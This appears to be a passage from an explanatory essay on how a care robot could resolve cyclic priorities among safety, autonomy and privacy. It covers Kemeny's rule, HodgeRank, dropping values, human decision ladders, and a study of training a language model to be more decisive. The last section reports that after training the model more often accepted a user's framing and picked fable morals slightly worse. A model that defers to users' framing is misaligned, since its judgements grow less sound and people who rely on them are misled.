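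### Overturning the least certain verdict

Any ordering of the three values overturns at least one of the verdicts. Under a rule that John Kemeny introduced in 1959, the robot chooses the ordering with the lowest total penalty for overturned verdicts. The penalty for overturning a verdict is the confidence in it minus the confidence in its opposite, so overturning "safety over autonomy" adds 90 − 10 = 80 points.

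| Ordering | Verdicts overturned | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| safety, autonomy, privacy | privacy over safety | 20 |
| privacy, safety, autonomy | autonomy over privacy | 60 |
| autonomy, privacy, safety | safety over autonomy | 80 |
| safety, privacy, autonomy | autonomy over privacy; privacy over safety | 80 |
| autonomy, safety, privacy | safety over autonomy; privacy over safety | 100 |
| privacy, autonomy, safety | safety over autonomy; autonomy over privacy | 140 |

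The rule chooses safety, autonomy, privacy. With that ordering as a strict priority, the robot tells the family about the heart tablet.

Kemeny's rule, usually applied to voters, picks the ordering that disagrees with their rankings on the fewest pairs in total. Peters (2026) explains in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* that this is the same as minimizing the total margin of the majority verdicts that the ordering overturns. On each pair, the number of disagreements is at least the size of the minority, and overturning the majority adds its margin to that number.

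A simpler rule, Slater's, minimises the number of overturned verdicts and ignores their strength, according to *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017). The top three orderings in the table tie under this rule. With more values, the two rules can give different results. In the earlier list where "tidiness over safety" was the only error, Slater's rule overturns that verdict. But if the designers were 95% sure of it, and only 55% sure of each of the two verdicts that put autonomy and privacy above tidiness, Kemeny's rule would overturn those two instead, because their combined strength is 20, compared with 90 for "tidiness over safety".

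Finding Kemeny's ordering is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Researchers proved this in 2001 for any even number of voters from four upwards, but the case of three voters stayed open until July 2026, when Peters settled it with a proof that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi 2026) gives a separate proof. This difficulty doesn't affect a robot with seven values, because its computer can check all 5,040 orderings in a fraction of a second. The designers' main problem is deciding whether the verdict that Kemeny's method overturns is the one that should be overturned.

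### Which verdict deserves to go

Suppose the confidences are independent chances of being right, and some ordering of the three values is correct. The ordering safety, autonomy, privacy has only a 51% chance of being correct. The chance that privacy ranks above safety falls from 60% to 30%, because the other two verdicts together imply the opposite. Confidence in those two should also fall, from 90% to 84% for safety over autonomy and from 80% to 66% for autonomy over privacy. The cycle is therefore evidence against all three verdicts, including the ones that Kemeny's rule keeps.

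Low confidence can also be a poor reason for overturning a verdict. The designers may be unsure about privacy because they don't know how much the woman's secrets matter to her, while she may have no doubts. If "privacy over safety" is her own verdict about her own secrets, the designers aren't entitled to overrule her just because they are surer of their other verdicts.

If the percentages were shares of a panel's votes, at least one panel member would have to be inconsistent. The three shares add up to 230%, but by the mixture test, consistent rankings can give a total of at most 200%. The same limit rules out a cycle when every member is consistent and every verdict has more than two-thirds support. Madarasi proves that this threshold is sharp, since finding Kemeny's ordering is NP-hard under any weaker requirement on support.

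Percentages from a language model need similar care. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* suggests that the cycle may come from the model switching between several orderings, each consistent on its own. If so, finding out what makes the model switch would be more useful than overturning a verdict. Switching can't fully explain shares of 90%, 80% and 60%, however, because they add up to 230% and a mixture of orderings has the same 200% limit.

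Kemeny's rule chooses an ordering that keeps as much of the designers' stated confidence as possible, and the robot can explain its choices by that one ordering. The designers remain responsible for the verdict they overturned, so they should approve and record the change themselves rather than let a program make it unnoticed.

### Fitting the closest scores

Designers can give each value a score and measure how badly the scores fit the verdicts, instead of overturning verdicts directly. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) introduced HodgeRank, a method for this, in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. It treats each verdict as specifying the difference between two scores. With the earlier margins, safety should score 80 points more than autonomy, autonomy 60 more than privacy, and privacy 20 more than safety. No scores can meet all three conditions, so the method finds the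 scores that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

When every pair of values has a verdict, a value's score is the total margin of the verdicts in its favor, minus the total margin of those against it, divided by the number of values. Safety gets (80 − 20) / 3 = 20, autonomy about −7 and privacy about −13.

| Verdict | Margin | Difference in scores | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety over autonomy | 80 | 27 | 53 |
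| autonomy over privacy | 60 | 7 | 53 |
| privacy over safety | 20 | −33 | 53 |

Differences between scores always add up to zero around a loop, but these margins add up to 160. The best fit spreads that excess evenly over the three verdicts, so the leftovers are equal. The squared leftovers make up 82% of the sum of the squared margins, so the scores account for only 18% of what the designers said, although they produce the same ordering as Kemeny's rule.

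In a pure cycle with 60% confidence in every verdict, all three scores are zero and the leftover is 100%. Designers who thought the values equally important would also get three zeros, but no leftover. Jiang and colleagues therefore want every ranking to include its leftover as a "certificate of reliability". They add that a large leftover need not indicate error, because judging by several criteria can produce real cycles.

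HodgeRank needs only a standard least-squares calculation, so it stays fast for long lists, but it can overturn more verdicts than necessary. If the designers were 75% sure of "privacy over safety", HodgeRank would score safety at 10, privacy at −3 and autonomy at −7. That ordering overturns two verdicts, including one the designers are 80% sure of. Kemeny's rule would overturn only "privacy over safety".

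The leftover can also show which parts of the ranking are unreliable. Its curl part comes from cycles of three values, and its harmonic part comes from longer loops that no verdicts cut across. If most of the leftover is curl, the ranking is probably reliable for values ranked far apart and unreliable for those ranked close together. A robot could then act on "safety over tidiness" while treating privacy and truthfulness as undecided, instead of discarding the whole ranking.

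A small leftover doesn't guarantee that the robot will produce the same ranking tomorrow. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three language models compare people in need of housing or emergency care. They measured consistency within a run by counting cycles of three, and stability by comparing the rankings from separate runs. Llama was always the most consistent and Qwen the most stable. A program that picked a random ordering for each run and used it throughout would be perfectly consistent, but its rankings would be unrelated from one run to the next. Pokharel and colleagues also warn that when a judge's verdicts contain many cycles, a person's place in the ranking depends on arbitrary features of how the method resolves those cycles.

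Designers still have to decide how much remaining inconsistency in a robot's verdicts is too much. They are responsible for that limit and for what the robot does when the inconsistency exceeds it.

### Setting values aside

A robot can also escape a conflict by ignoring a value for one evening. Grandi and colleagues, whose planning model sorts values into priority levels, call a set of values a contraction if at least one plan satisfies all of them. Ignoring every value would qualify, so they define two ways of giving up as little as possible:

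- A contraction is "qual-minimal" if no other contraction contains all of its values and at least one more.
- A contraction is "quant-minimal" if no other contraction contains a larger number of values.

The two definitions give different results in the earlier choice between calling an ambulance crew, which satisfies only safety, and keeping quiet, which satisfies autonomy and privacy. No plan satisfies safety together with another value, so {safety} is qual-minimal, but it isn't quant-minimal because {autonomy, privacy} has two members. The robot could do either under the qualitative definition, but if it must give up as few values as possible, it keeps quiet, even though the woman may die.

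On the first evening, the robot could tell the family, press her or keep quiet, and each option satisfied two of the three values. In this case, both definitions allow the robot to drop any one value, which also breaks the cycle. If it ignores privacy, "safety over autonomy" is the only verdict left, and telling the family satisfies both remaining values. But if it ignores autonomy, it can press her just as consistently. The designers still have to decide which value to drop, and their verdicts conflicted on that question.

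Splitting privacy into three values can distort this count, as it did the vote among values. If the robot always satisfies or violates the three together, keeping quiet and pressing her satisfy four values each, while telling the family satisfies two. Telling the family is then no longer quant-minimal, although nothing has changed for the woman. It is still qual-minimal, so the qualitative definition is safer, though it settles fewer cases.

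Setting a value aside fully protects the remaining values but may leave that one with no protection. Once the robot ignores privacy, for example, it rates telling the daughter and telling the whole street as equally good. Designers can prevent this by measuring how badly each option violates the ignored value and using that to break ties. Whoever wrote the list of values is responsible for the result, though they may not have realised that the length of the list could decide what happens to a patient.

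### Asking a person

The designers could leave the choice to the people involved. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) describes how people and a care robot might share the decision about what to do when a patient refuses medicine. It uses a "decision ladder", a diagram that breaks a decision into steps. The robot handles the routine steps, such as noticing that a dose is due and checking whether the medicine is critical. Clinicians, carers and patients predict the consequences, compare the options and decide whether autonomy or preventing harm has priority.

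In this model, people make the moral choice in advance, and the robot carries it out by following rules with "unless" clauses:

| Medicine | Condition | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| critical | urgent | gives the medicine and calls for support at once |
| critical | less urgent | gives it and calls for support on a two-hour timescale |
| not critical | fewer than ten refusals in a row | accepts the refusal and counts it |
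| not critical | ten refusals in a row | calls for support and restarts the count |

When the rules are written down, people can trace a decision back to those who made it and can also find mistakes. For a critical medicine of medium urgency, the English version of the rules has the robot wait two hours, while the coded version has it act within a minute. People who approve the English version may therefore get a robot that follows a different rule.

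The rules settle only one verdict in the cycle, the one between safety and autonomy. They don't cover privacy, although every call for support tells somebody about the refusal. They also don't require a check that the patient is competent to refuse, though Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may need to assess her state of mind in real cases. Their case is hypothetical, and they leave consulting clinicians and carers to future work. The rules are therefore a plan for where human judgement should enter, and there is no evidence yet that the judgements would be good or that people would agree on them.

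A robot could instead ask someone on the evening itself. This leaves all three verdicts as they are, because the person only has to pick one option and doesn't need an ordering. But asking can violate the value in dispute. For example, the robot can't ask the daughter whether to tell her without telling her. It can ask the woman without revealing anything, so it should usually ask her first, unless an overdose has left her too confused to answer.

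Asking a person also takes time. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving ambulance, which must make ethical decisions both quickly and competently. It argues that finding the best answer often takes too much computation, so a machine may have to accept one that is good enough. With seven values and a handful of options, however, waiting for the person usually takes longer than the computation. The nurse may be asleep, and Winfield's rescue robot had only seconds to choose between two people.

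A robot that waits for a reply is still acting, and in the heart tablet case it is keeping quiet. That is sensible early in the evening, because the robot can tell the family later but can't take back a secret it has told, but it is a bad default once the woman has chest pain. Designers therefore need to set a deadline and choose what the robot does if nobody answers by then. They could use the ordering from Kemeny's rule to choose that action. If they don't choose one, the robot will keep doing whatever it does while waiting, and they are responsible for that too.

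The people may also disagree, and a majority vote among them can recreate the cycle. Townsend and colleagues want stakeholders to choose from behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", as if they didn't know which position they would occupy. This may keep the daughter from favouring her own peace of mind, but two impartial people can still disagree about how much a secret matters. It seems better to settle in advance who decides what. For example, the woman could decide about her secrets while she is competent, and the nurse could judge the medical risk.

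Of these remedies, asking a person makes it clearest who is responsible, provided that the person had enough time and information to decide. A nurse who has only ten seconds to choose between two buttons cannot reasonably take responsibility for the outcome.

### Training a model to be decisive

If a robot runs on a language model, its developers may try to train it not to hesitate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for good moral arguments would improve its moral judgement.

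They used a larger model to extract 185 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic solver then checked that each of the two duties in a dilemma could be fulfilled alone but not both together, and 156 dilemmas passed. The solver can't represent one duty outweighing another, so it can confirm that two duties conflict but not that the choice between them is hard. An easy case, such as Plato's borrowed weapon, could pass as well as a hard one, such as Sartre's student.

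The training worked as follows:

1. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, received a dilemma and one of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, and wrote eight answers.
2. The same model judged which answer in each pair argued better. It saw all 28 pairs in both orders, and a judgement that changed with the order counted as a tie.
3. The training rewarded answers that won more comparisons, with a penalty for answers longer than the others.

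The model became more decisive. It used "must" and "should" more often, and on ambiguous dilemmas from a separate test, swapping the two options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. Its judgement did not improve in step:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with whoever told the story, from both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
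| Picked the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training did not make the model more consistent on every task. When it compared arguments written by people, swapping the order of the arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of cases after training, up from 29.9% before.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, and each version only once. The framing figures are also uncertain, because the model scored its own replies. A larger model's scores also showed that the problem had grown, but they put accepted framings at 54.3% of the untrained model's replies, compared with 5.2% in the small model's scores. The fable result doesn't depend on a model as judge, and it is the best evidence here that verdicts can become slightly worse as they become more consistent. Two variants of the training showed the same pattern.

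The study measured whether verdicts stay the same when the order changes. It did not measure whether they form a cycle, and firmer verdicts can make a cycle worse. If training led a robot to give all three verdicts in the designers' cycle every time, each would have a margin of 100. HodgeRank would then return three scores of zero and a leftover of 100%, and Kemeny's rule would find a three-way tie. The designers would also no longer have the 60% figure that let them identify which verdict to doubt.
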